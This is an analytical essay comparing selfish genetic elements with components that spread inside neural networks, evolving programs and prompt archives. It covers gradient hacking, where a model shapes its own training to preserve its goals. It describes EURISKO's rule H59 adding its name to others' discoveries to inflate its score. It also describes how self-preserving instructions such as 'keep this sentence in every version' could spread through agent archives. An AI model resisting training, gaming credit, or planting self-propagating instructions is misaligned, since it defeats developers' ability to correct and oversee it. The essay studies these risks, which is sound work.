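A transposon that kept adding copies would eventually ruin its host. Charlesworth and Charlesworth (1983), in *The population dynamics of transposable elements*, asked what could keep the number of copies steady. Let n be the average number of copies per individual. In each generation, each copy has a chance u of producing a new one and a chance v of being lost, so copying and loss together change the average by n(u − v).

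One possibility is that copying slows as copies accumulate. If u falls as n rises, the average settles where u equals v. Charlesworth and Charlesworth used the rule u = u₀/(1 + an), where a sets how strongly copying slows, which gives a balance at n = (u₀ − v)/(av). With u₀ = 0.01, v = 0.005 and a = 0.05, that is 20 copies. They then simulated populations of 50 individuals that started with about ten copies each, and after 1,000 generations the average was 19.6.

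The other possibility is selection. Let s(n) be the proportion of its fitness that an individual with n copies loses by gaining one more. Selection on individuals enters through the covariance in Price's equation. For small costs, that term is about −s(n) times the variance in copy number between individuals. If the copies are scattered at random over a very large number of possible sites, the variance is about equal to the average, n. Adding the two effects gives

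change in n ≈ n × [u − v − s(n)]

The number of copies settles where s(n), the reduction in the host's fitness from one more copy, equals u − v, the net rate at which each copy makes new copies.

If every copy reduces the host's fitness by the same amount, s is constant and the expression in brackets has the same sign whatever n is. Copies accumulate without limit if s is smaller than u − v, and disappear if it is larger. For example, if the net copying rate, u − v, is 0.0001 per generation, a fitness reduction of 0.00005 per copy lets the number of copies double about every 14,000 generations, while a reduction of 0.0002 makes it fall to zero. Even if s exactly equalled u − v, the balance would not be stable, because nothing would bring the number back after a disturbance.

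A stable balance requires each extra copy to do more harm than the one before. *Transposable element number in mixed mating populations* describes two ways transposons do harm. A transposon can disrupt a gene by landing in it. If each insertion does this independently, each copy adds roughly the same harm. Two copies in different places can also be mistaken for a matching pair during recombination, which can delete or rearrange everything between them. Adding one copy to a genome with n copies creates n new pairs, so the harm from this second process rises faster as n grows.

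If each pair reduces fitness by two in a million, then s(n) = 0.000002 × n. With the same net copying rate of 0.0001, copying and selection balance at 50 copies. Below 50, copying adds more copies than selection removes, and above 50 the reverse is true. At 50 copies, all the pairs together reduce the host's fitness by only about 0.25%.

Effects this small are hard to measure directly. The textbook note gives a typical rate for fruit flies of about one movement per 10,000 transposons per generation. Even at that rate, the number of copies would double in roughly 7,000 generations, a short time in evolution, so something must be opposing the increase. The same principle applies to other selfish elements. In one grasshopper, a single B chromosome slows development so slightly that researchers can barely detect it, while two make the animal almost sterile.

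### Why mixing between hosts matters

In *Selfish DNA: a sexually-transmitted nuclear parasite*, Hickey (1982) used a mathematical model to show that outcrossing, or mating between individuals that aren't close relatives, can let a transposon spread through a population even if it does major damage to its host.

A transposon may start out in only one of an animal's two sets of chromosomes. If it copies itself to enough places on the other set, almost every egg or sperm will contain at least one copy, and k will be close to 1. The condition for spreading, 2k(1 − c) > 1, then holds for any cost c below about 50%. In each generation, mating brings the transposon into families that didn't have it before.

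In a strictly clonal line, offspring inherit the parent's whole genome, so they all receive the transposon even if it never moves. Making extra copies therefore doesn't spread it to more offspring and only makes its carriers decline faster.

Blumenstiel explains that recombination also helps transposons by separating them from the damage they cause. Suppose a transposon makes a new copy that lands in an essential gene and destroys it. In a sexual species, some offspring inherit the old copy without the new one. In a clonal line, the two copies stay together, so each harmful insertion permanently burdens every transposon in that genome.

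Goddard, Greig and Burt (2001), in *Outcrossed sex allows a selfish gene to invade yeast populations*, directly tested how outcrossing affects the spread of a selfish gene called VDE. VDE makes an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome, if it lacks VDE, at the site where the gene would be. The cell repairs the cut by copying from the intact chromosome, which copies VDE across. VDE rose from 21% to 55% in four generations in six outcrossed populations, but its frequency didn't change in six inbred ones. Inbred yeast mostly mate with relatives that have the same version of the chromosome, so there is rarely a chromosome the enzyme can cut.

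If VDE were helping the yeast, its share should have risen in the inbred populations too. It didn't change there, which puts any effect on the cells' growth at under 1%. Goddard, Greig and Burt estimated that 82% of individuals in the outcrossed populations came from outcrossing, and that VDE's transmission rate, k, was 0.74. If VDE doesn't harm the yeast and gains nothing from the inbred remainder, its share, q, should rise by 0.82 × (2k − 1) × q(1 − q) per generation. Starting from 21%, this gives 54% after four generations, very close to what they observed.

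Records of wild British plants support this. Burt and Trivers (1998), in *Selfish DNA and breeding system in flowering plants*, found B chromosomes much more often in plants that must outcross than in inbred ones. In their model, outcrossing makes it easier for harmful B chromosomes to spread but harder for helpful ones. That makes sense, because a helpful chromosome does best when its carriers' descendants keep it, and outcrossing keeps moving it into families that then compete with its original carriers.

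Sex also works against transposons. Bast and colleagues (2019) point out that it makes selection better at removing harmful copies and helps the host evolve defences. Without sex, transposons may accumulate because selection is too weak to remove them. Ågren and Clark raise a similar problem for self-fertilising plants, which tend to have smaller effective populations, where chance has more influence and selection less. A slightly harmful transposon may therefore persist in an inbred line, although it is unlikely to invade one.

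Mixing doesn't have to involve sex, either. Bacteria reproduce by dividing, yet they also carry transposons, though fewer than organisms with complex cells do. Some bacteria pass one another plasmids, small loops of DNA that can promote their own transfer. A harmful element dies out if it has no way, sexual or otherwise, to leave a declining line.

### Conditions for selfish spread

These cases suggest three conditions for a harmful element to keep spreading through a population:

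- It has a route to being copied that doesn't depend entirely on its host's success. For the P element this is transposase, and for the *t* haplotype it is the poisoning of other sperm. The route has to remain open, since a driver that has displaced every alternative no longer gains anything from driving.
- Hosts mix, so that the element keeps reaching hosts that lack it. Copying an AI model's checkpoint whole is strictly clonal in this sense. Merging models provides mixing, and so does letting agents read one another's files.
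- Much of the cost falls on others, such as sperm without the driver or later offspring with two copies. The carrier can bear some of it, but with fair transmission from the other sex and k = 0.9 in its own, a loss of 29% of its offspring is already enough to stop the spread.

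## Subnetworks under gradient descent

A harmful gene needs its own way of being copied, and a subnetwork inside a single neural network seems to have none. Gradient descent adjusts each weight separately, and no step copies the weights of one circuit (a subnetwork that does a particular job) over those of another. Training can strengthen or weaken a circuit, but it doesn't make more copies of it.

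A trained network may contain several circuits that do the same thing, because different neurons can learn the same function from the same examples. This isn't copying, since none of the circuits got its structure from another. Neuroscientists have considered whether copying happens in brains, an idea known as the neuronal replicator hypothesis. According to *Coupled Hebbian learning and evolutionary dynamics in a formal model* (2015), one group of connections would have to act as a template for another, much as a strand of DNA does. When the paper came out, the hypothesis was untested and how the copying could work was an open question. Ordinary training programs have no mechanism for copying one circuit's structure to another.

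Networks are hard to train to copy themselves, even when that is the goal. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, trained small networks of about 20,000 weights to output their own weights, one at a time. They also trained one network to recognise handwritten digits as well as copy itself, using the sum of the two losses. Copying improved at first, then got worse as digit recognition got better. The network reached 90.41% accuracy on digits, compared with 96.33% for an identical network trained only on digits. With further training, the copying error rose sharply. A different weighting of the two losses might have changed this, but copying deteriorated even though the loss rewarded it. A circuit's ability to copy itself would be even less likely to last if the loss didn't reward it at all.

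Chang and Lipson also repeatedly replaced a network's weights with its own predictions of them. Without training in between, the weights quickly went to zero. A network whose weights are all zero outputs zero for every weight, so it copies itself perfectly and does nothing else. This looks like copying bias, because each round of copying shrank the weights and nothing selected among networks.

### How close training comes to natural selection

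Gradient descent does resemble natural selection in one respect, which is that large circuits can grow faster than small ones. Take the simplest path through a network, in which a weight u connects the input to a neuron and a weight v connects that neuron to the output. The strength of the path is s = uv. Let σ be the strength that would make the loss as low as possible, and let the loss be ½(σ − s)². If the training steps are very small, we can treat training as continuous, with time t equal to the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Each weight then moves down its own slope:

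du/dt = v(σ − s)

dv/dt = u(σ − s)

The strength changes at the rate v × du/dt + u × dv/dt, which is (u² + v²)(σ − s). If u and v start out equal they stay equal, so u² and v² are both s, and

ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived this equation for networks whose neurons only add up their weighted inputs. A more realistic network followed the predicted curve reasonably well on the one task they tried, though they expected the fit to vary between tasks.

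The equation is close to the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population:

dp/dt = p × (fitness of the type − average fitness)

Here p is the type's share of the population. In both equations, growth is proportional to present size. A path that starts at s = 0.001 with σ = 1 strengthens slowly, then quickly, and reaches half strength at t = 3.5. With σ = 2 it reaches half strength at t = 1.9, so the network learns stronger relationships sooner.

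The difference is that the path's growth rate is 2(σ − s), where σ − s is how much the loss falls for each unit of added strength. The path therefore grows only while growth reduces the loss. If the path is useless, σ is 0 and the equation becomes ds/dt = −2s², so the path shrinks.

When two paths do the same job, each grows at the rate 2(σ − s₁ − s₂) per unit of its own strength, so the ratio between them never changes. If each path instead has three equal weights in a row, the stronger one gains share. A single such path obeys ds/dt = 3s^(4/3) × (σ − s), so when two of them share a job, one that is eight times as strong as the other grows twice as fast in percentage terms. The path that starts out stronger can take over most of the job before the other has grown much.

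Something like this happens in networks that learn clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. These networks represent the numbers as points on circles, and only some of the circles they start with survive training. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) found that circles with large initial signals and gradients tend to survive. A component can also get ahead by being more useful. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) describes how pathways race to solve a task, and how those that serve the most kinds of input learn fastest and come to dominate. Luck may therefore help determine which component wins, but the winner still grew because its growth lowered the loss.

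Some researchers treat gradient descent as a kind of evolution. Frank shows that the Price equation describes both. Grimmer (2026) proves in *Direct From Darwin* that gradient descent with the right kind of added noise is a faithful simulation of evolution in an asexual population. But in both accounts the individual is a complete set of weights, so the equivalence doesn't cover parts of a network reproducing separately. Selfish elements also do badly in asexual populations.

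*Pruning as Evolution* (2026) applies the replicator equation inside a network, to groups of weights. Fitness here again means contribution, so groups that contribute less than average shrink towards extinction. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) calls training "Darwinian selection" among circuits and offers a rule of thumb for which ones survive. But natural selection also requires the survivors to multiply.

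### Circuits that training fails to remove

Some parts of a network escape gradient descent altogether. A neuron that outputs zero for every input has no effect on the loss, so its incoming weights get no gradient. It persists, but it has no way to spread. Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

new weight = (1 − step size × decay rate) × old weight

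With a step size of 0.0003 and a decay rate of 0.1, a weight that gets no gradient halves about every 23,000 steps. Developers often exempt some weights from decay, and those can last throughout training.

A slightly harmful circuit can also last because training is noisy. *Fruit of Preterition* describes the biological version, in which selection reliably acts on a variant only if its effect on fitness times the population size is at least about 1. Below that, chance dominates. Its author hopes to apply this kind of reasoning to circuits in Claude, Anthropic's language model, but it isn't obvious how, since a single network has no population size to put into the formula.

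The nearest equivalent is probably the noise from computing each step on a small batch of examples. If the noise in a weight's gradient is 1,000 times as large as the average gradient, the average gradient takes about a million steps to move the weight further than the noise does, because its effect grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the effect of the noise grows only with the square root of that number. A circuit that does very little harm could therefore easily survive until training ends.

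Other circuits last because the rest of the network has come to depend on them. Suppose an early layer represents dates in an awkward code, and later layers learn to read it. A plainer code might work better, but a small change to the early layer alone would garble the dates and raise the loss. Gradient descent follows the local slope, so it may never reach the better code. Like the worm gene *pha-1*, the circuit then looks essential, although a network that never learned the code would do without it.

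Later layers' dependence on a circuit can also help it grow. In the equations for the simple path, u changes at a rate proportional to v, so the more the later layer uses the neuron's output, the faster the earlier weight learns. This growth stops when s reaches σ. A circuit that every later layer relies on ends up well protected, but there is still only one copy of it.

### Experts that get more of the work

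The clearest case of runaway success inside a network comes from mixture-of-experts models, which contain groups of subnetworks called experts. A small router scores the experts for each piece of input and sends that piece to the few with the highest scores, so the model can have a very large number of weights but use only a fraction of them at a time.

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the router tends to settle on the same few experts. The paper called this imbalance "self-reinforcing" because favoured experts get more training, which makes the router choose them even more. *Robust Experts* (2025) traces the start of the imbalance to random initial weights, which give some experts an advantage before the first training step. An expert that the router never chooses may get no gradient.

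A model with two experts shows when this runs away. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, assumes that an expert's score rises whenever the router chooses it and otherwise fades. If y is the first expert's score minus the second's, then on average

dy/dt = a × tanh(y/2T) − γy

- a is how much being chosen raises a score.
- γ is how fast scores fade.
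- T, the temperature, is how evenly the router spreads its choices for a given difference in scores.
- tanh(y/2T) is the first expert's share of the inputs minus the second's.

If a is less than 2γT, the scores return to equality after any disturbance. If it is greater, equality is unstable and one expert ends up with most of the inputs. With T = 1 and γ = 0.1, the threshold is a = 0.2. At a = 0.3, one expert receives 93% of the inputs, even though the two experts are equally good. A constant push of less than about 0.04 towards the other expert does not reverse this imbalance.

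Kiselev's rule rewards an expert just for being chosen, which is close to a pure transmission advantage. Real training is less arbitrary, because the expert that gets more inputs becomes better at handling them. Each step lowers the loss, yet the model may end up worse than one that had trained all its experts. When Kiselev trained a small network with a built-in bias towards one expert, a strong enough penalty on imbalance evened out the load and also reduced the error.

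Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, compared how long a neglected expert takes to recover under gradient descent and under replicator dynamics if it becomes the better choice. Let p be the neglected expert's probability in a two-expert model, and Δ its advantage over the other expert.

Replicator dynamics: dp/dt = p(1 − p)Δ

Gradient descent on the scores: dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²Δ

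The extra factor arises because a small p slows the expert's growth in two ways. The expert's score moves slowly because changing it has little effect on the loss, and each change in the score has little effect on p. With Δ fixed at 1, an expert that starts at 0.1% reaches 50% after 6.9 units of time under replicator dynamics and after about 506 under gradient descent. A new selfish gene can grow by a steady percentage each generation while it is still rare, but anything rare that competes under this form of gradient descent grows much more slowly, even when it is better than its competitors. Most large models are trained with optimisers that enlarge small gradients, which may shorten the delay.

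Xu and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model in which the experts keep learning, that no expert's probability ever falls to zero. They then trained a small language model with eight experts per layer and no load balancing. The suppressed expert took longer to recover when they removed a signal that helped the router identify which class of text suited that expert.

Developers usually don't wait for recovery. A common remedy adds a penalty to the loss:

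total loss = task loss + λ × n × Σ(fᵢ × Pᵢ)

n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of inputs that expert i gets, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts, the part after λ equals 1 if the load is even and 4 if one expert gets everything. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) warns that a large λ can harm the main task, and describes an alternative that leaves the loss alone. After each batch, the program lowers a small bonus on the scores of overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

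Neither method checks whether a heavily used expert performs well enough to justify its use. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the hardware runs best when the load is even across experts, while the model may need an uneven load. Xu and colleagues add that an even total load can hide concentration, since different inputs may each rely heavily on a different expert.

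Expert imbalance is the closest thing to selfish spread in ordinary training. The favoured expert receives more inputs, but its weights are not copied to other experts.

### Behaviours that produce their own training examples

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so a behaviour that it shows often also turns up often in the training data. This sounds like a route to selfish spread. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) works out the mathematics for a model that chooses among several behaviours with probabilities wᵢ. If behaviour i earns reward rᵢ, and R is the average reward, then gradient descent changes the behaviour's score at the rate

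wᵢ × (rᵢ − R)

A behaviour's score changes faster when the behaviour is common, but whether it rises or falls depends on how its reward compares with the average. Suppose the model shows one behaviour 90% of the time, for a reward of 0.5, and another 10% of the time, for 0.6. The average reward is 0.51, so the common behaviour's score falls at a rate of 0.009 and the rare one's rises at the same rate. Frequency alone gives no advantage, but a better behaviour that the model hardly ever tries will become more common very slowly, just as a rarely used expert does.

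Other training methods are more exposed. Suppose a developer has a model attempt many tasks, keeps every answer that passes a check, and trains the model on all of them. The model has two behaviours whose answers pass equally often, but one produces three separate answers per task and the other produces one. If the model learns to reproduce the mix of kept answers exactly, the first behaviour's share p becomes 3p/(1 + 2p) after each round, rising from 10% to 25%, then to 50% and 75%. It would keep rising as long as its answers passed more than a third as often as the other's.

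This meets the definition of a selfish component, since the behaviour spreads by producing more examples and could do so while getting worse results. The calculation is hypothetical, and the advantage would disappear if the developer gave each task the same total weight. The component that spreads is also a behaviour carried by text. The circuits behind it get stronger because the model keeps training on its own output, which doesn't happen in a single pass over a fixed set of examples.

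### When people copy the weights

People do copy weights, and most of this copying is vertical. Frank gives the example of methods that train a population of agents and replace a weak agent with a clone of a strong one. Every circuit in the strong agent gets exactly one new copy, so none has an advantage over the others.

Merging models gives selfish circuits more opportunity to spread. Plain averaging treats all circuits alike, but some merging methods keep only the largest weight changes from each parent. Under these methods, a circuit made of a few large changes would have a transmission advantage over one made of many small changes, whether or not it was more useful. This advantage could add up only over many rounds of merging, and testing the merged models would remove a circuit that did obvious harm.

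Developers also sometimes make a model deeper by duplicating a block of its layers and then training it further. This puts a second copy of each circuit in the block into the same network, much as a transposon copies its DNA within a genome. The developer chooses the block, however, so a circuit is copied only because of its position. Further training also weakens the copies. In the simple path model, two full-strength copies have a combined strength of 2σ, which is too much, so gradient descent shrinks each to half strength.

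Distillation does not copy weights, so the student model develops its own circuits. It can still pick up traits that have no visible connection to the training examples, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. A circuit in the teacher could spread to the student only by affecting the outputs that the student trains on.

### Gradient hacking and meiotic drive

In all these cases the circuit does not affect the training process. Gradient hacking is the theoretical possibility that a model, or part of one, influences its own training so that the updates preserve it or change it in a direction it favours. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, has compared this with meiotic drive, in which a gene gets into more than its fair share of eggs or sperm. She presents the comparison as speculation and distinguishes two kinds of gradient hacking.

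In one kind, training produces a model that pursues goals different from those its developers wanted. Such a model might work out that further training could change its goals, and act to prevent this. Elmore thinks the closest biological parallel is cancer, where a line of cells escapes the body's controls. The other kind needs no goals or planning. Some circuits might resist being rewritten and so last until the end of training. She expects this to be more common where something shields part of a model from updates, or where disturbing that part would raise the loss. She compares this second kind to meiotic drive.

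The comparison helps explain how a circuit could last without serving the objective and without anything in the model intending it. But a driver also displaces its rivals and so ends up in more offspring. A circuit that resists updates stays in one place in one network, like a memory note that nobody can delete. For the parallel with drive to hold, the circuit would also have to gain extra copies, perhaps through repeated merging.

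Most importantly, Elmore sees no direct counterpart to genetic recombination in gradient descent. Recombination keeps reshuffling genes, so a gene may have different partners in the next generation, and it succeeds in the long run by helping to build a good organism. In gradient descent, the same weights stay together throughout training.

The lack of recombination probably matters less for single weights than for groups of weights. Natural selection acts on whole organisms and needs recombination to separate good genes from the bad ones beside them, whereas gradient descent computes a separate slope for every weight. But it computes each slope as if the other weights were fixed, so two circuits that depend on each other can protect each other, as the date code and its readers do. Dropout, which switches off a random set of neurons at each training step, partly offsets this because a circuit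 can't depend on any particular partner being active. But it also favours networks with backups, so it may leave more circuits doing the same job. Merging networks is closer to recombination, but it also gives circuits new hosts to enter, which training a single network doesn't.

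## Rules, programs and prompts in evolving populations

Some AI systems copy their parts. They keep a population of rules, programs or prompts, make altered copies of the better ones, and delete others to make room. One part can leave many more copies than another for reasons that may have nothing to do with how well it does its job.

### A rule that took credit for others' work

The best-known accident of this kind happened in EURISKO, a program that searched for new ideas in fields such as mathematics, chip design and a naval war game. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program stored every concept, including each of its own rules, as a separate record with a Worth, a score between 0 and 1,000 for how useful it had been. One record's Worth fell from 500 to 400 after EURISKO spent time looking for analogies to it and found little. Other things being equal, rules with a higher Worth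 were more likely to run.

Rules could also act on rules. One rule was to try generalising anything that EURISKO had often used successfully. EURISKO applied this to a rule called H12, making a looser version by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version was useless, so EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. EURISKO's rules therefore varied, gave rise to other rules, and lasted or disappeared according to their track records.

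H59 was one of the first rules that EURISKO wrote, and it quickly reached almost the highest possible Worth. Lenat could not see why until he monitored it closely and found that whenever a new conjecture got a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

A log of a 1981 run in the archive SAILDART (1981) labels tasks with tags such as "CreditTo H7". Credit was stored as an ordinary entry in a record, and the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, which would have included any safeguard written there. Lenat eventually added a small protected layer that the rest of the system could not modify.

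H59 resembles a meiotic driver in that it interfered with how credit was shared out, as a driver interferes with how chromosomes are shared out. But Lenat mentions only one H59, and its high Worth made EURISKO more likely to run it, not necessarily to copy it. High Worth could have led to copies, since EURISKO tried to generalise rules with a record of success. Even then, a copy would have inherited the advantage only if it wrote its own name on the list, because writing "H59" would have raised the Worth of the original.

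H59 took unearned credit, but there is no evidence that it spread, so it falls one step short of being a selfish component. It is still important because nobody designed the trick. The evidence is thin, since Lenat gives the case one paragraph and, according to LessWrong, the status of EURISKO's source code was unknown until after his death in 2023.

By contrast, EURISKO also wrote a rule to delete all machine-written rules, on the grounds that they were terrible. This rule was one of the first that EURISKO deleted, which ended the problem. Lenat also acted as a check during the war-game project. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, he went through the results, deleting rules he thought invalid and rewarding ones he liked.

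### Parasites in Tierra

In most simulations of evolution, a person chooses the criteria for survival and the simulator copies whatever meets them. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, argued that this limits what can evolve, and put the copying code inside the programs instead. His system, Tierra, set the programs no task. It began with one handwritten program of 80 instructions in a memory with room for 60,000. The program measured its own length, reserved a block of memory of that size, and copied itself there one instruction at a time. Tierra flipped a random bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. When memory was nearly full, it deleted programs, mainly old ones and those that had made many errors.

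The memory soon held about 375 programs, and parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of running time. A single flipped bit could produce one:

1. The original program marks the start of its copying code with one pattern and its own end with another. The flip turns the first pattern into the second.
2. The altered program now finds its "end" too early, and measures itself as 45 instructions long.
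3. It copies only those 45 instructions, so its offspring have no copying code.
4. Tierra stops programs from overwriting one another but lets them run one another's code. When one of the offspring searches for copying code, it finds a neighbour's and uses that.

The parasite didn't directly harm its host, but competed with it for space. The parasite had the advantage where Tierra's settings favoured small programs. It couldn't take over, because once hosts became scarce, most parasites were too far from any copying code to reproduce. They made errors, Tierra deleted them, and the hosts recovered. Short transposons similarly depend on enzymes from longer ones.

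Some programs of 79 instructions evolved resistance to the parasite, and a parasite of 51 instructions later evolved a way around it. Other programs exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran their copying code, the code replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with theirs, so from then on the parasite copied them instead of itself. These programs drove the parasites to extinction. Their descendants included programs that could reproduce only beside similar programs, and later cheats of 27 instructions that intercepted what passed between neighbours.

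Parasites also copied carelessly and moved pieces of code between programs. Ray found that this shuffling could keep evolution going even without random mutation.

Tierra shows that when programs copy themselves in a shared memory, a very small accident can produce one that lives off the others. These parasites are a precedent for how selfish components might arise, but they aren't examples of such components, because they were whole programs rather than parts of a host and Tierra had no objective that they could fail to serve.

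### Replicators from random code

Ray wrote his first self-copying program by hand. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether one could appear without a designer. They started with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes. In each round, their simulator joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program, and separated the halves, without using any score to decide which strings to keep. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, but two of those copied a byte from one place to another, so a string could overwrite itself or its partner.

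Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Takeovers were about as common when they turned off random mutation. When they stopped the runs after 128 rounds, only 3 in 1,000 had a takeover, so successful replicators were rarely present at the start. They concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

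A follow-up from the same Google team changes that conclusion. The 2024 experiments detected a replicator only after it had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that runs a program beside random strings and checks whether its copies still work after several rounds of copying. The first replicator in a soup appeared after about 5 million tested programs. Among purely random strings, the first appeared after about 29 million, but after only 450,000 when half of the bytes were instructions. Random search can therefore find replicators faster than interaction if it uses a suitable mix of bytes.

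Replicators still have to interact with other programs to spread, because otherwise they have nothing to overwrite. When Knierim and colleagues restricted how copied pieces of code could combine, replicators still appeared but didn't take over the soup.

Even in the ordinary soup, when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues added a working handwritten replicator to random soups, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of them. A partner's code or a random mutation can destroy a replicator while it is still rare.

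The programming language also matters. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over in nearly every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the researchers never saw a replicator arise. The shortest they could write by hand took 60 bytes, or 25 in a variant of the language, though these spread readily once inserted. Replicators presumably arise more easily where a short instruction is enough to make a copy. For an agent that can write files, "copy this note into every new file" is only seven words, although the agent still has to obey it.

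### Code that does nothing

Genetic programming gives programs a task, whereas programs in the soups only had to copy themselves. It mutates programs, swaps pieces between them, and keeps those that score better. According to *Going back to our roots*, a work on computing methods that borrow from biology, the programs tend to grow almost without limit unless researchers restrict their length. It describes this growth as ubiquitous and resource-intensive, with both good and bad effects on how programs behave. Evolved code also contains repeated patterns, somewhat like the repeats in natural genomes.

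One explanation is that idle code protects working code. Suppose a program needs 50 lines to work, and each child gets one change at a random line. With no other lines, every change hits working code, but with 150 idle lines added, three in four changes do nothing on average. When most changes to working code are harmful, the longer program has more working children, even though its score is no better. The benefit disappears if longer programs get proportionally more changes, because each working line is then as likely to change as in the shorter program.

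Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw something similar when they let programs evolve on one long strip of memory. Many replicators consisted of a long idle stretch followed by a short working part. This was probably because the computer started running code at random places, and starting in the middle of a replicator usually caused an error. A longer idle stretch made errors less likely but also slowed copying.

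Idle code that spreads by protecting neighbouring code fits the definition of a selfish component, because its copying advantage doesn't come from doing the task. It is a mild case because all the code in the program benefits equally, so the idle code has no transmission advantage over the rest.

### Prompts that evolved in a market

A random change usually breaks a program, but a language model can reword a prompt in many ways that still work. This makes prompts much easier to evolve. In the arithmetic markets that Pilgrim and colleagues ran, every agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, so they had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The other charged one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) that the agent wrote, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens. The averages over ten runs were:

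| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding prompts with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

When removal was random, only rewording and chance could change accuracy, and it rose about half as much as in the market with fines. Bias in how copies were reworded may therefore explain a good part of the improvement in the market with fines, though final accuracy there was still significantly higher than with random removal. The evidence for selection is stronger in the market that charged for tokens, because accuracy fell there even though rewording, if anything, raised it.

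That market did not reward accuracy. Accuracy collapsed because a model that writes out its working gets more answers right but also uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens was 0.82. By the final rounds, its prompts contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory" and "Do not write a single word".

These prompts evolved, but they were not selfish. A prompt spread because its agent made money, which was what the market selected for, even if the payment rule was a very poor way to get correct answers. In Price's equation, this success belongs to the covariance term. A passage also could not be copied more often than the rest of its prompt, because the program took one whole prompt from one parent. The agents never communicated, and their earnings were their only influence on which prompts the program copied.

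The only remaining step where a selfish component could arise was the rewording, in which a separate call to the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrote each parent's prompt and was allowed to add or remove sentences. If some sentences survived rewording better than others for reasons unrelated to earnings, they would have a transmission advantage.

### A program that stopped its own mutations

An experiment by Hintze shows that a change to the copying step can spread. In his main design, where each model's program trains the next model, he started one population of 100 with a model that made exact copies of its program only 5.5% of the time. Every model could use the same amount of computation, so those that copied accurately and with little computation left more working offspring. After 16 generations, 92% of copies were exact. Two mutations, which slightly enlarged the models and raised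 their learning rate, accounted for the improvement.

An earlier run selected only for replication speed. In one generation, a mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could replicate, and the population died out in the next generation.

In a different design, each model writes a program that copies the model's weights, changes a few at random and saves the result as the offspring. The program also contains a controller for a simple task, catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Models with better controllers had more offspring. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out because harmful mutations built up faster than selection removed them.

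Twelve populations at that rate survived through an unexpected edit, in which the characters "#0" appeared in the line that changed the weights. The programs were in Python, which ignores everything after a "#" on a line, so they kept copying the weights but no longer changed them. Models with this edit took over because none of their offspring had harmful new mutations. Their controllers also stopped improving, and all 12 populations stopped changing.

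The edit spread by changing how its host was copied, not by making the host better at the task. Like protective idle code, it fits the definition of a selfish component but gives the rest of its host the same advantage. It was not simply harmful, since most populations that kept mutating at this rate died. In 80 further populations, Hintze gave any exact copy a fitness of zero, and all 80 died out.

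Text that had no effect on success decayed. One line of models carried a short story in its comments. The story shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes over 300 steps and lost its title. Another line carried 100 facts, of which 26 changed. A hitchhiking passage is therefore unlikely to stay intact for long unless it is copied almost exactly or something protects it.

A large language model wrote Hintze's first programs, so none of his replicators arose by accident. The method is also not yet practical for capable models. He had a model with 0.6 billion weights train a child model on its own output, which takes about two days on a specialised chip. On benchmarks, the child recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. It copied the replication program far better, often exactly, because that program repeatedly added its own text to the child's training. This gave the program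 a transmission advantage, but someone had built that advantage in.

### Passages in archives of prompts and agents

Hintze points out that in most systems that evolve programs or agent code, the language model makes the changes but does not itself reproduce. Some systems separate these roles less clearly. Promptbreeder (Fernando et al., 2023) evolves task prompts together with the instructions for rewriting them. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents that edit their own code to produce new agents.

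Hitchhiking is the easiest way for a useless passage to persist in such an archive. In eight of the ten runs in which Pilgrim and colleagues charged for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single founding prompt. A pointless sentence in that prompt could have reached all 20 agents if it survived the rewording.

A passage that influenced how it was reworded would last longer. If an ordinary sentence has an 80% chance of surviving each revision, it has about an 11% chance of surviving ten. If the words "keep this sentence in every version" raised the chance per revision to 98%, the chance of surviving ten would be about 82%. This seems most likely to work when an agent edits its own code, because the agent may treat the sentence as an instruction as well as text to revise.

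Selfish components could also arise in Promptbreeder, where an instruction for rewriting prompts survives along with the task prompts that accompany it. An instruction that changed almost nothing might survive by leaving a good prompt alone, much as "#0" did.

So far, the passage persists only among the descendants of one prompt. To spread further, it has to enter prompts from other lineages. Nisioti and colleagues list Promptbreeder among the systems in which a language model also combines candidates. Suppose the model merges two prompts and keeps about half of the text from each. A passage that it kept 90% of the time, because the wording made it seem essential, would have the same advantage as a meiotic driver with k = 0.9. While rare, the passage could spread even if its carriers left up to 44% fewer copies.

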